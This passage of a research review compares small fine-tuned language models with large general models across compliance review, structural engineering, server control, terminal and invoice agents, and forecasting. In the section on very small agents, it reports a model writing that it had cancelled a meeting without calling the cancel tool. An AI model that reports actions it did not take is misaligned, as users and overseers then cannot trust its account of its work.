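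One field, Disposition, records whether the agent dealt correctly with the outcome of the call. The model got it right in 48 of 53 cases, or 90.6%, and the overall compliance result, which depends partly on this field, was also 90.6%. But the model output "Pass" for Disposition every time, so it missed all five calls that should have failed. Finding these rare bad calls is much of the reason for a compliance review. The 8-billion-parameter model in PayPal's other study made the same type of mistake when it approved commands that it should have held back.

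The paper's headline figure is 100% accuracy on the most critical field, the AI disclosure. A rule in the software can explain this more simply than tuning, because it searches the transcript for an exact phrase and overrides the model's answer. Manoharan and colleagues credit 20 extra training examples in which the agent used almost the right words, but we cannot tell from the test whether those helped.

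The study also concludes that the small model matches the accuracy of large general models. It gives prices and response times for GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus but no accuracy scores, so it contains no head-to-head test of quality.

### A test with better controls

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OraclePhys*, avoided many of these problems by choosing a task whose answers a computer can calculate. Each question describes a steel-framed building in words: its height, the size of the columns on each storey, where the diagonal braces are, any damage, and the sideways force from an earthquake. The model has to rank the storeys by how much they deform relative to their height. For storey k the quantity is

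drift = (u_k − u_(k−1)) / h_k

where u_k is how far the floor at the top of the storey moves sideways, u_(k−1) is the same for the floor below, and h_k is the storey's height. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three floors move 0.5, 1.3 and 1.6 inches and that each storey is 156 inches high. The storeys themselves deform by 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 inches. The second has the largest drift, about 0.005, and engineers call it the governing storey.

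No single sentence in the description gives the answer. In one question, storey 3 has the lightest columns but also some braces, while storey 5 has heavier columns and no braces, and storey 5 governs. The researchers calculated the right answers with a finite-element program, which divides the structure into small pieces and solves their equations together.

Li and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B on buildings of three or four storeys and tested it on buildings of five or six. They also made a harder test by randomising column sizes, braces and damage, because ordinary buildings follow design habits that a model could exploit without working out the physics. A classifier that only counted words found the governing storey 63% of the time on the ordinary test and 26% on the harder one, close to the 18% that guessing would give. Every model answered the same 150 questions.

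| What answered the hard test | Help or training it had | Share of governing storeys found |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-line engineering formula | Reads the column and brace sizes directly | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Instructions only | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 worked examples in the prompt | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, first round of tuning | 3,760 labelled buildings | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, final version | The same, then harder buildings and questions about alterations | 0.73 |
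| A specialised neural network that reads structured data instead of text | Buildings from the same generator | 0.73 |

Asked to find the right storey in 150 questions, the final 8-billion-parameter model was 30 percentage points more accurate than Opus prompted with worked examples. Only one of the two models was right on 61 of the questions, and it was the small model on 53 of those, far more than chance would produce.

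The 32 worked examples tested whether Opus's result came from misunderstanding the task or the answer format. If so, the examples should have raised its score, but it fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain. Opus also had extended reasoning switched on, so the researchers had not handicapped it by running it without reasoning. Annotators' conventions cannot explain the gap, because the labels came from physics. Memorised test questions cannot explain it either, because the test buildings were new and taller than those in training.

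As another control, Li and colleagues checked what the small model had learned by training copies of it on the same descriptions but with different kinds of answer. They then gave every copy two worked examples to show the format. On the ordinary test, the copy trained on full rankings found 74% of governing storeys. A copy trained only on the size of the largest drift found 50%, and one trained on whether the building passed a safety limit found 32%, about the same as the untrained model's 30%. A copy trained on shuffled, meaningless rankings found 37%, so practice with the format had contributed little.

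This finding matters for the plan to train specialists on an agent's logs, because those logs may record only whether a run succeeded. In this experiment, the model learned almost nothing from pass-or-fail labels about where the weakness was. The experiment covers simplified physics, so it is unclear whether the same holds for invoices.

Opus might have improved with hundreds of examples in its prompt, which the controls did not test. It was given 32, while the small model trained on several thousand. The small model's fair lead is also 0.23 rather than 0.30, because Opus did better without the examples and a company would use its better setting. After training on only the first set of buildings, the small model scored 0.66 and led Opus by 0.16, so some of the final lead came from later training. Li and colleagues found that the choice of extra examples mattered more than the number. Their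 last doubling of ordinary training data raised the hard-test score by 0.02, while a second round of harder buildings raised it by 0.09.

They also tested only one large model, untuned and without tools. They acknowledge that a model with tools would probably solve the task, since it could run the same kind of calculation that produced the labels. An engineering firm would very likely work that way. The experiment shows that tuning can give a small model a skill that a large one lacks without tuning or tools, but it doesn't show that the small model is the firm's best way to get the answer.

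### Weaknesses the studies share

| Study | Tuned model | Labelled examples for tuning | Large or general rivals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christou and Tsoumakas | 0.36 to 3 billion parameters | Up to 200,000 | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, no worked examples | 53,123 in the general collections |
| Jhandi and colleagues | 0.35 billion | 187,542 | ChatGPT, Claude and ToolLLaMA, from about 2023 | 1,100 |
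| Manoharan and colleagues | 8 billion | 188 | None with an accuracy score | 53 |
| Micallef and Borg | 0.13 to 0.3 billion | 595 to 1 million per task | 55 open models, with no examples or one | 111 to 5,000 per task |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion | 3,760, then further rounds | Claude Opus 4.8, with no examples or 32 | 150 |

The tuned models usually learned from thousands of labels, while the large models were given few or none. A company with 4,000 labelled cases could also use them to help a large model, for instance by having software add the past cases most like the new one to the prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas cite work from 2023 in which this method improved the results of OpenAI's models on relation extraction, but they did not use it with the general models they tested. They also left GPT-5.4 on its default setting, which does no reasoning before it answers. They describe their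 result as a comparison with general models under a minimal prompt, but a reader who sees only the scores could easily mistake it for a comparison with the best those models can do.

None of the five studies tuned a large model, so they provide no results for a large specialist like the one in the earlier invoice table. This gap matters most to a company that cares about every point of accuracy, because a large model trained on the same labels might beat the small one. It matters less to a company that has already ruled out tuning a large model because of cost.

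Comparisons often use outdated large models, partly because studies take months to write and publish. The ToolBench comparison is the extreme case, but even GPT-5.4 had a successor by April 2026. The delay also affects small models such as OPT-350M, which is weak by current standards. An outdated comparison can therefore wrongly favor either side, though the large model is usually the easier one to update, since researchers can switch to a stronger one by changing a name in the software.

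Small tests have wide margins of error. Manoharan and colleagues put theirs at about 10 percentage points either way, and the margin is much wider for rare cases. Their test had only five bad calls, and a model that catches 45% of bad calls would still miss all five about one time in twenty, so five cases are too few to estimate its true catch rate precisely. The stronger evidence of a fault is that the model never output "Fail" in 53 attempts.

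Large test sets also do not show how much a result would change if the researchers trained the model again. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version once. One of their 3-billion-parameter models scored zero because it wrote out reasoning where the label should have been, and another scored 0.28 because it used labels from the wrong collection. Including two worked examples in training and in the prompt fixed both problems. A company can catch such failures before deployment, but they show that a single training run is not a reliable guide to the next.

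Most of the specialists were also tested on cases from the same source as their training data, which helps them because they have learned the patterns of that source along with the task. In the security-document study, the tuned model led the large general models by 15 to 20 points on the study's own benchmark but by only 7.4 points on real documents from outside it. Li and colleagues' tuned model kept its gains on taller buildings and reworded descriptions, but all those questions came from one generator. On heat-flow problems with the same underlying structure, the model did no better than guessing.

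A company's own past invoices come from the same source as its future ones, so a test on held-back invoices is closer to real conditions than a test on another company's invoices. The risk is that the invoices change over time, for example when a new supplier or form appears.

### How long a specialist's lead lasts

None of these studies tested the same specialist against each new general model as it came out, so the evidence on how fast a specialist's lead shrinks is indirect. The longest-lasting lead is in relation extraction. On TACRED, a dataset with 41 relation types, two specialised classifiers from 2020, SpanBERT and LUKE, have published scores of 0.71 and 0.73. Six years later, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.45 with a plain prompt. The set-ups differ, however, because the older models received extra information about each name.

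Labeling conventions are a plausible reason for such a long lead. Even a more capable model cannot infer an annotator's private rule from a label name that doesn't contain it. The lead could shrink quickly if someone wrote the rules into the prompt. A company's invoice codes and complaint categories are also conventions, so a specialist trained on them may keep its advantage through several generations of general models, unless the written instructions convey them well enough.

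Tuned small models are more likely to lose their advantage on skills that do not depend on private rules. The physics in the building problems is public, so general models can improve at it or call a program to do it. A developer can also train its next general model on more Maltese text, and Micallef and Borg's results suggest that this would help more than making the model bigger.

In medicine, the clearest cases of a general model matching a specialist involve models of similar size, and the general model catches up because it is given source material, not because it is newer. *MedMeta* (2026) compared Google's MedGemma, which has extra medical training, with the general model Gemma on writing the conclusions of meta-analyses, which pool the results of many medical studies. When the models had to rely on what they had learned in training, automated judges rated MedGemma's conclusions significantly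 higher. When the software supplied the underlying studies, neither human experts nor automated judges found a significant difference. MedGemma's advantage had mostly been in recalling facts, which the models no longer needed to do once they had the studies.

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medically tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than its general counterpart on two tests of medical jargon and was more overconfident about medical terms. Tuning had put too much weight on the parts of the model that respond to jargon, which distorted its existing knowledge rather than reorganising it.

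Both medical models had broad training in a field rather than practice on one task with correct answers. To test whether such broad training helps, Christou and Tsoumakas gave a 3-billion-parameter model about 80 million extra tokens of literary text before tuning it to find relations between characters, and its scores changed by at most 0.002. Their small models had beaten GPT-5.4 because they were tuned on labelled relations. The medical results are therefore a reason to be cautious about models advertised as specialists in a whole profession, more than about a model that a hospital tunes to sort one type of form.

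Evidence from finance and law is thinner. PayPal's transcript review is a financial task, but it has no accuracy scores for the general models, so it cannot show which models did better. The Maltese benchmark offers a little evidence on law, because two of its tasks are sorting and summarising European Union legal documents. The tuned models beat the open general models on both, but Micallef and Borg left both tasks out of their side test with GPT-4o.

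A company can also defend a lead by keeping its labelled examples and tuning a newer small model on them. Christou and Tsoumakas needed about 16 hours on one consumer graphics card to train each of their smallest models, so retraining takes little compute once the examples exist. Keeping the examples up to date takes more work. Jhandi and colleagues point out that online services change and new tools appear, so a tool-calling specialist may need frequent retraining, while a general model might adapt from a few examples of the new tool in its prompt.

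## Tests across model sizes and task lengths: is there a minimum threshold?

A head-to-head test compares only a few models, so it can't show how models of intermediate sizes perform. To look for a minimum threshold, researchers run models of many sizes, from very small to fairly large, on the same task with the same instructions and software. A threshold shows up as a jump in the results between two neighbouring sizes. If the results then stay flat for all the larger models, the task also has a plateau. The models on either side of a jump may differ in age and training as well as size, so these tests locate the threshold only roughly.

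### A jump in a server-control test

Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) ran one of the clearest tests of this kind in *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*. HAProxy is a program that spreads a website's requests over several servers. It stops using a server that has crashed, but its standard methods keep sending requests to one that works but occasionally returns an error.

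Chauhan and Pendyala set up groups of three to nine servers in which every third server failed on 5% of its requests. Every 10 seconds, a language model received a table of each server's traffic and errors. The model could change a server's share of the traffic, take the server out of service, put it back or do nothing. Each run lasted 10 minutes, enough for 60 decisions, and ordinary code blocked drastic steps such as removing two servers at once.

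The study covered 15 open models in 224 runs. Models above the threshold cut the errors that users saw by about 88% compared with runs without intervention, with little difference between models of 4 billion and 35 billion parameters. Smaller models were erratic. In the worst set-up, users saw nearly eight times as many errors with a 2-billion-parameter model as with no intervention. About 13% of requests failed, far above the faulty server's own 5% error rate, so the model had probably taken every server out of service for part of the run.

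| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Runs in which it removed exactly the faulty servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 350M | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.7 | 1.7 | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 2 | 2 | 38% |
| Granite 4.0 Micro | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4 | 4 | 94% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 5 | 2 | 94% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 30 | 3 | 69% |
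| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 35 | 3 | 94% |

Chauhan and Pendyala put the threshold near 3 billion active parameters and note two exceptions. Gemma 4 E2B reached the plateau with 2 billion, and Granite 4.0 Micro missed it with 3 billion. Both exceptions disappear if we count total parameters instead, because all seven models with 3 billion or fewer fell short and all eight with 4 billion or more reached the plateau. Fifteen models are too few to settle which count matters. The test also included no Granite model larger than Micro, so Micro's failure may reflect its model family more than its size.

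The height of the plateau is partly due to the set-up. The models typically took one to two minutes to remove the first faulty server, and errors continued in the meantime. In 83 of the 149 runs where a model removed exactly the right servers at some point, it had reversed that decision by the end. The instructions may have encouraged this by requiring the model to restore traffic to a server whose errors had stayed at zero, since a server that receives no requests has no errors.

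Longer reasoning used about ten times as many tokens per decision but didn't change the typical reduction in errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reduced errors by 74% at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 88% at its lowest, because it took so long on each one that it completed fewer than half of the 60 decisions.

Chauhan and Pendyala instructed the model to move traffic away from any server with errors. A short script could do the same, but they compared the models only with doing nothing. Their result is better evidence about how reliably a model of a given size follows a simple rule than about how a company should run its servers. Removing servers also made the slowest 5% of requests take about 2.6 times as long, because the remaining servers had to handle more traffic.

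Other tests across model sizes show a similar lower limit, but without such a clear jump. In *Toward Agentic SysAdmin* (2026), a test on network administration, a 1.2-billion-parameter model got fewer than 10% of the tasks right, whichever agent framework it used. Above that size, the choice of model mattered more than the parameter count, and a Gemma model with about 4 billion effective parameters consistently beat two 8-billion-parameter models. *AgentFloor* (2026) compared 16 open models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters with GPT-5 on tool use. The smaller models were good enough for much of the short, structured work, but large models still did better on tasks that needed deeper planning.

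### How very small agents fail

Below the threshold, the models in the HAProxy test made opposite kinds of errors. Qwen3 1.7B never removed a healthy server but found only half of the faulty ones. Granite 4.0 Micro found every faulty server, but a third of the servers it removed were healthy.

*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied even more basic failures in models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. In one experiment, a half-billion-parameter model with 12 tools solved 42% of 24 office tasks, such as setting a reminder. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the software required a tool call. For example, it wrote that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels meetings. In a forecasting experiment, the weakest models gave no readable answer.

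The model also repeated calls that had just failed. Agent frameworks normally add a failed call and its error message to the model's input, on the assumption that the model will then try something else. In all six models Gumaan tested, this made the model more likely to repeat the call. Among four possible next calls, the failed one had about 6% of the probability before the attempt and 54% after it. Most of the increase came from the text of the call, which the models tended to copy, and the error message had little influence either way.

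Gumaan then tried several changes to the software. Blocking any call that had already failed cut exact repeats from 31% of failed actions to 8%, but the model still solved only 42% of the tasks. In one task, it had sent the same faulty file-saving command five times. With the block in place, it kept the command and added pieces of the error message to it. Deleting the failed attempt from the input raised repeats to 80%, because this model always chose the most probable token and so produced the same call from the same input. An instruction not to repeat failed calls raised the success rate to 58% without clearly reducing repeats, and Gumaan does not claim to know why. The success rates are rough because there were only 24 tasks, but the experiment shows that better software can reduce repeated errors without making the model any better at the tasks.

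### Familiar cases and new ones

The comparisons above used models as released. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) compared specialists of different sizes. They fine-tuned 14 models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, to predict a person's next choice in a psychology experiment, such as which option the person would pick after seeing the rewards from earlier choices. The training data held 10.7 million choices from 160 experiments.

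The score depends on how much probability a model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and giving two options equal probability scores 0.69. The test used people left out of the tuning data, in experiments that the data included. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.731 before tuning and 0.528 after. A tuned 14-billion-parameter model did only slightly better, at 0.509. Across the eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most cleanly, tuning affected the score roughly ten times more than size did.

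They then tested the same models on 18 experiments that were not in the training data.

| | Familiar experiments, new people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Range of scores for the eight tuned models | 0.509 to 0.537 | 0.788 to 1.033 |
| Gain from a Qwen3 model ten times larger, before tuning | 0.062 | 0.118 |
| The same gain after tuning | 0.014 | 0.104 |
| Tuned models, out of 14, that beat the best untuned model | 14 | 3 |

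Tuning removed most of the advantage of size on familiar experiments but hardly any of it on new ones. On new experiments, larger models were still clearly better, and their advantage showed no sign of levelling off up to 14 billion parameters. An untuned 14-billion-parameter model beat 11 of the 14 specialists.

The likely reason is that tuning taught the small models the patterns of the 160 experiments, which made up for most of what they lacked in general ability. Those patterns help less in a new experiment, so a model has to rely on its general training, and larger models gained more from that training. Similarly, a small specialist that matched a large model on a company's invoices may fall behind when the invoices change. A company should therefore test unfamiliar cases separately and find out how often they arrive.

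Training on more kinds of experiment might help the small models transfer, but Oh and Gobet did not test this. They varied the amount of data but kept all 160 experiments in every version of the training set, and each doubling improved results less than the one before.

The experiment also shows that the model size a task requires depends on the tuning. Oh and Gobet looked for the smallest model that could match Centaur, an earlier 70-billion-parameter model tuned on the same data. They varied the rank of the LoRA adapter, which is the width of the thin grids A and B and limits how much tuning can change. Matching Centaur took 8 billion parameters at rank 4, 3 billion at rank 8, 1.7 billion at rank 16, and 0.6 billion at rank 32 and above.

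### Why scores level off

On familiar experiments the tuned models may have been close to the best possible score, because people's choices are partly random. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, proposes a general measure of this limit, the reliability ceiling:

R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right answer, in bits, before anyone sees the input, and I(X; Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. R* is therefore the share of the uncertainty that the input removes, and it depends only on the task. A model can use only the information in its input and training, so making it larger cannot raise its performance above this ceiling.

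Suppose a company sorts complaints into 16 equally common categories, so H(Y) is 4 bits. Four in five messages fit exactly one category. The rest fit two equally well, because the right one depends on the customer's contract, which the message doesn't mention. Choosing between two equally likely options takes 1 bit, so the average uncertainty left after reading a message is 0.2 bits, and R* is 3.8 / 4, or 95%. The best possible model gets 90% of the messages right, because it can only guess on the ambiguous ones and gets half of those right.

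Majumdar divides the gap below 100% into a resolvable part, which more information would close, and a subjective part, which it would not. In the complaints example the whole gap is resolvable, because adding the contract to the input raises the ceiling to 100% for both small and large models. If the choice between the two categories were a matter of taste, more information would not help. A company whose results have stopped improving should therefore check for missing information before it pays for a stronger model.

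The theory is sound within its scope, but it is hard to tell from scores alone whether a task has reached its ceiling. Majumdar points to public benchmarks on which the best models now score almost the same. Their scores are close to perfect on mathematics benchmarks and well below that on most writing benchmarks. The theory predicts this pattern, but the scores could also be similar because the best models share a weakness that a later model will overcome.

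The HAProxy plateau has a different cause. The table contained all the information the models needed, since healthy servers never returned errors, and two of the models identified the faulty servers in every run. The reduction stayed below 100% mostly because the models took time to respond and didn't always stick to their decisions.

Accuracy can also stay flat as models grow because all the models tested are too small for the task. In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested two older model families, OPT and Pythia, on multiple-choice mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed near 20% from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and Marín concluded that going beyond 1 or 2 billion parameters brought little improvement. But guessing would have scored 25%, so these models were all below the threshold for the task. By 2024 a 3.8-billion-parameter model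 had passed 60% on the full MMLU test. Marín ran the tests in January 2024 and warns that newer models are considerably more complex.

### Long tasks

In a long task, small differences between models can grow large. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the task succeeds only when all n steps are right, then

success rate = pⁿ

A model that gets 98% of steps right completes a 30-step task 55% of the time, while one that gets 99.5% right completes it 86% of the time. A test of 100 single steps would barely separate the two, since the first would average two errors and the other would usually make one or none. To complete 95% of 30-step tasks, a model needs to get 99.83% of steps right, or make about one mistake in 600. The minimum accuracy per step therefore rises with the length of the task.

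The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that nobody repairs an error. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tested these assumptions by joining up to 20 short software tasks into a chain. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the tasks when it did each one separately, so the formula predicts that it would complete 35% of 20-task chains. It completed 73%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the end of the chain and the earlier results that mattered for it. *APIFlow-Bench* attributes the rest to real competence.

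By contrast, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster with task length than independent errors would predict, and attributes this to correlation between errors. Correlation alone would have the opposite effect, because errors that cluster in a few runs leave more runs with no errors. A better explanation is that one error makes the next more likely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that after a tool call that strayed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to stray too. In 2,518 recorded runs, agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely noticed their own errors.

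The formula is therefore a useful baseline but a poor forecast, and how often an agent catches its errors matters a great deal. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds a check after each step, which changes the probability of a correct step to

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

Here c is the share of errors that the check catches, r the share of caught errors that the model then repairs, f the share of correct steps that the check wrongly flags, and b the share of wrongly flagged steps that the model damages in trying to fix them. Suppose p is 98%, with invented values for the rest. If c and r are both 80%, f is 5% and b is 10%, success over 30 steps rises from 55% to 69%. If f and b are both 20% instead, success falls to 24%, so an overcautious check can be worse than no check. The formula still assumes that steps are independent, and *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* presents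 the benefit on long tasks as a hypothesis that its data do not yet test cleanly.

### Small and large models on terminal tasks

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured how often small models solve long tasks and how well they recognise a correct result. In these tasks, an agent types commands in a terminal to configure systems, repair code or process data. The paper compared three open models: Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters; Tmax-9B, which is the same model after further training on terminal tasks; and the much stronger GLM-5.2. Each model tried every task in a set of 100, called TBLite, 32 times, starting afresh each time.

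| Result on TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | Tmax-9B | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved in a single attempt | 42.0% | 55.1% | 72.8% |
| Tasks solved at least once in 32 attempts | 85.0% | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Tasks solved when the model picks one of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 55.4% | 64.6% |
| How far the model overestimated its chance of success | 38 points | 22 points | 13 points |

The small models could solve most of the tasks, but not reliably. On this set, tuning made the model more reliable, raising its single-attempt rate by 13 points, but did not increase the share of tasks it solved at least once. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a harder set of 89 tasks, tuning raised the single-attempt rate from 21.6% to 31.5% and the share solved at least once from 56.2% to 61.8%. GLM-5.2 solved 62.3% of those tasks on a single attempt, and Tmax-9B needed 32 attempts per task to come close to that.

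Repeated attempts help only if something can pick out a successful one. Picking at random from Qwen3.5-9B's attempts solved 42% of the TBLite tasks, and a perfect pick would have solved 85%. Qwen3.5-9B solved 54% when it chose among its own attempts, and GLM-5.2 raised that to 65% when it did the choosing. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded once in 32 tries but judged 31 of them successful. Both models judged from a record of each attempt and could not run their own tests, so software that checks the final result might do much better.

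Small models also overestimated their chances of success. Before starting one task, Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of success at 88%, then failed all 32 attempts. This is a problem for any system in which a small model handles routine cases and escalates hard ones, because the model often can't distinguish between them.

Suvarna and colleagues sorted the failed attempts by cause and found the same main faults in all three models: repeating steps, ignoring part of the instructions, and checking the result poorly. The small models made these mistakes more often. On tasks like these, a small model's success rate falls gradually as the work gets harder, without the sharp drop seen in the HAProxy test.

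### Where a stronger model helps most

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of agent work, testing eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Three of the models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were frontier models, meaning the most capable their developers offered at the time. The other five, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 nano, were cheaper but ran in providers' data centres, so the results are little guide to how models that fit on a laptop would perform.

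Shi and colleagues defined a task's difficulty as one minus the average score of all the runs on it. About 22% of the tasks fell into the easiest of ten groups and 15% into the hardest. The frontier models' lead was small on the easiest and hardest tasks and largest on those with a difficulty between 0.3 and 0.7.

The definition of difficulty guarantees part of this pattern. A task counts as very easy only if nearly all the models solve it, so even with perfect scores the frontier models could have led by at most 16 points on average in that group. The useful finding is that so many tasks are very easy, since a cheaper model is enough for them. A company can't sort its own tasks this way without first running several models on them.

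The frontier models used fewer tokens than the weaker models at every level of difficulty, and only 42% as many on the easiest tasks. The weaker models misread instructions, repeated tool calls and checked results more than necessary. They still cost only a third to a half as much per attempt, because their tokens were much cheaper. The largest gap was 37 cents per attempt, on the fairly hard tasks.

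Harbor-Index is a set of 82 very hard tasks that the same team selected from this collection. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 28% of them in Codex, OpenAI's agent framework. A full run cost $178, or about $7.70 for each of the 23 tasks it solved. At the other extreme, the open model MiMo V2.5 Pro solved two tasks for $4, or $2 each, in Terminus-2, a general-purpose framework. A full cost per completed task would also include finding those two among the 82 and getting someone else to do the other 80.

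Some tasks in such tests are hard only because they are broken. When people reviewed the hardest candidate tasks, they rejected about a third for this reason. One test, for example, rejected correct programs because they lacked labels that the instructions never mentioned. A threshold measured on faulty tasks may partly reflect those faults.

### What sets the threshold and how fast it moves

Faulty software can also make a model look incapable. Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026), in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, ran 39 open models in a program for querying databases. About three quarters of the failures that they attributed to the models came after a model had made at least one tool call, so most of these models could at least use the tools. The program logged that it had refused a call but not what the model had sent. Once the researchers captured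 the calls, they found five defects in the program. For example, one tool required a field that a closely related tool prohibited. After five fixes, with no change to any model or prompt, six models each passed 6 to 21 more of the 30 test cases.

They also found a fault that may affect other tests of local models. With no limit on input length, a model of about 7 gigabytes took up 51 gigabytes of memory on a machine with 64. In ordinary logs, its runs looked just like those of a model that was too slow.

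Good software around a model can also make a large difference. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 54.5% of office tasks when it worked by typing commands, 34.8% when it worked through web pages, and 31.9% when it used a set of prepared tools. Shi and colleagues found a smaller effect among established agent frameworks, with a range of results about five times as wide across models as across frameworks. It is unclear whether small models gain more from good software than large ones do. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) tested this using five frameworks and models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters, and concluded that this set of models could not answer the question.

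The threshold therefore depends on the combination of model, task and surrounding software, so a minimum parameter count measured in one set-up doesn't apply to another. Software and tuning can change the threshold a lot, but only for a model that already has some ability at the task. The 1.2-billion-parameter model in the network tests failed with every framework, and blocking repeated calls did not help Gumaan's half-billion-parameter agent solve more tasks.

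Direct evidence on how fast thresholds fall is scarce, because researchers rarely repeat a test across model sizes with newer models. The HAProxy test allows a rough check because it includes two generations of Qwen models, with files dated about nine months apart. In the older generation, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell short and the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded. If the size needed for a given result had halved every 3.3 months, as the density trend suggests, the newer generation should have needed well under 1 billion parameters. Its 0.8-billion and 2-billion-parameter models were better than their predecessors at finding the faulty servers but still fell short. The threshold on this task therefore fell more slowly than general benchmark scores would imply. However, this is one task and one model family, and Gemma 4 E2B, released about a month later, did succeed with 2 billion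 active parameters.

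## Experiments in which the more capable model scored lower

Once a model is past a task's threshold, extra capability usually raises the score until it levels off. In a few experiments, however, the strongest model scored lower than a cheaper one. Some of these results may not be true reversals, because a strong model can score lower when the test is small or the prompt leaves out something the model needs.

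Researchers found some of the first clear cases in tasks designed to mislead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called hindsight neglect, which McKenzie and colleagues published in 2023. The model reads about a bet and decides whether it was worth taking, given the odds. In the prompt's worked examples, every good bet happens to win and every bad one loses, so the outcome alone gives the right answer. The test question might then describe a good bet that lost. Small models did about as well as guessing, and models trained with more than roughly 10^22 operations did worse, probably because they were better at picking up the misleading pattern. Few business tasks contain traps like this, so newer experiments on office work, forecasting and standard tests are more useful to a company.

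### Four invoices

The experiment closest to routine office work comes from two master's students at MIT. They worked with a company that handles more than $75 billion in supplier invoices a year to build a system of agents that investigate invoice errors, resolve them if they can, and otherwise pass them to a person with a recommended action. Rui Yang Teo describes the system in *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, an article the World Economic Forum published in August 2026.

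The students ran four combinations of models on the same 44 test invoices. The premium set-up, which paired the strongest reasoning model available with a premium model for reading documents, resolved 91% of the invoices without human help. A budget set-up resolved 95%, and a mid-tier one resolved 100%. Every failure occurred when the agent had to weigh five competing rules to decide whether two invoices were duplicates.

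In whole invoices, the premium set-up failed on four, the budget one on two and the mid-tier one on none. An exact sign test shows how easily chance could produce the gap between first and last. It uses only the invoices on which two set-ups got different results, and gives the probability that all of them would favour the same side if the set-ups were equally good. For four invoices that is

p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

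or one in eight, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Six invoices all going the same way would have passed it, with p at about 0.03. The gap between the premium and budget set-ups is weaker still, with p at 0.5 or more. A perfect score on 44 invoices is also less impressive than it sounds, because a system that fails on 5% of invoices would get all 44 right about one time in ten. Teo says that the sample is small and that the results are not a final ranking.

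Even if the gap is real, it is hard to interpret, because each set-up combined a reasoning model with a document reader and the scores alone don't show which of the two caused the premium set-up's failures. Teo names none of the models and gives accuracy for only three of the four set-ups.

It is also unclear what counted as a failure. An agent that passed a possible duplicate to a person took up a few minutes of that person's time, but one that paid the same invoice twice lost the company money. The share of invoices resolved without human help does not distinguish between these outcomes, so a model can score lower for being careful.

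The result on computation doesn't depend on those four invoices. To save money, the students kept the premium reasoning model but switched to a cheaper document reader. The agent then used about 68% more computation per invoice because it had to clean up messier text before working on the error. If the agent's cost rises in proportion to its computation, even a free reader would save money only if the original reader had made up more than about 40% of the bill.

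The students also compared a fixed sequence of agents with a design in which a supervisor checked each output and could send it back for another attempt. The supervised design was slower and used more computation, but both designs resolved the same invoices. Teo notes that the test invoices had clearly defined errors, so a second attempt may help more on ambiguous ones.

### Forecasts of growth that stops

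*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found reversals in far more data. It compared up to 30 models on forecasting tasks. Nearly all the models scored between 114 and 155 on Epoch AI's capability index. For each quantity, a model gave five estimates, ranging from one that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time to one that it should fall below 90% of the time.

The researchers scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

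CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or less, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If an outbreak ends up with 100 cases, a model that gave equal chances to 100 and 200 cases scores 0.5² × 100 = 25. A model that gave equal chances to 100 and 10,000 cases scores 0.5² × 9,900 = 2,475, so the size of an overshoot greatly affects the score.

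The table shows the rank correlation between capability and accuracy. It would be +1 if the more capable model always forecast better and −1 if it always forecast worse.

| What the models forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy game, nearest date | +0.67 |
| Strategy game, furthest date | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a sudden drop | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
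| House prices in 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in US states, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
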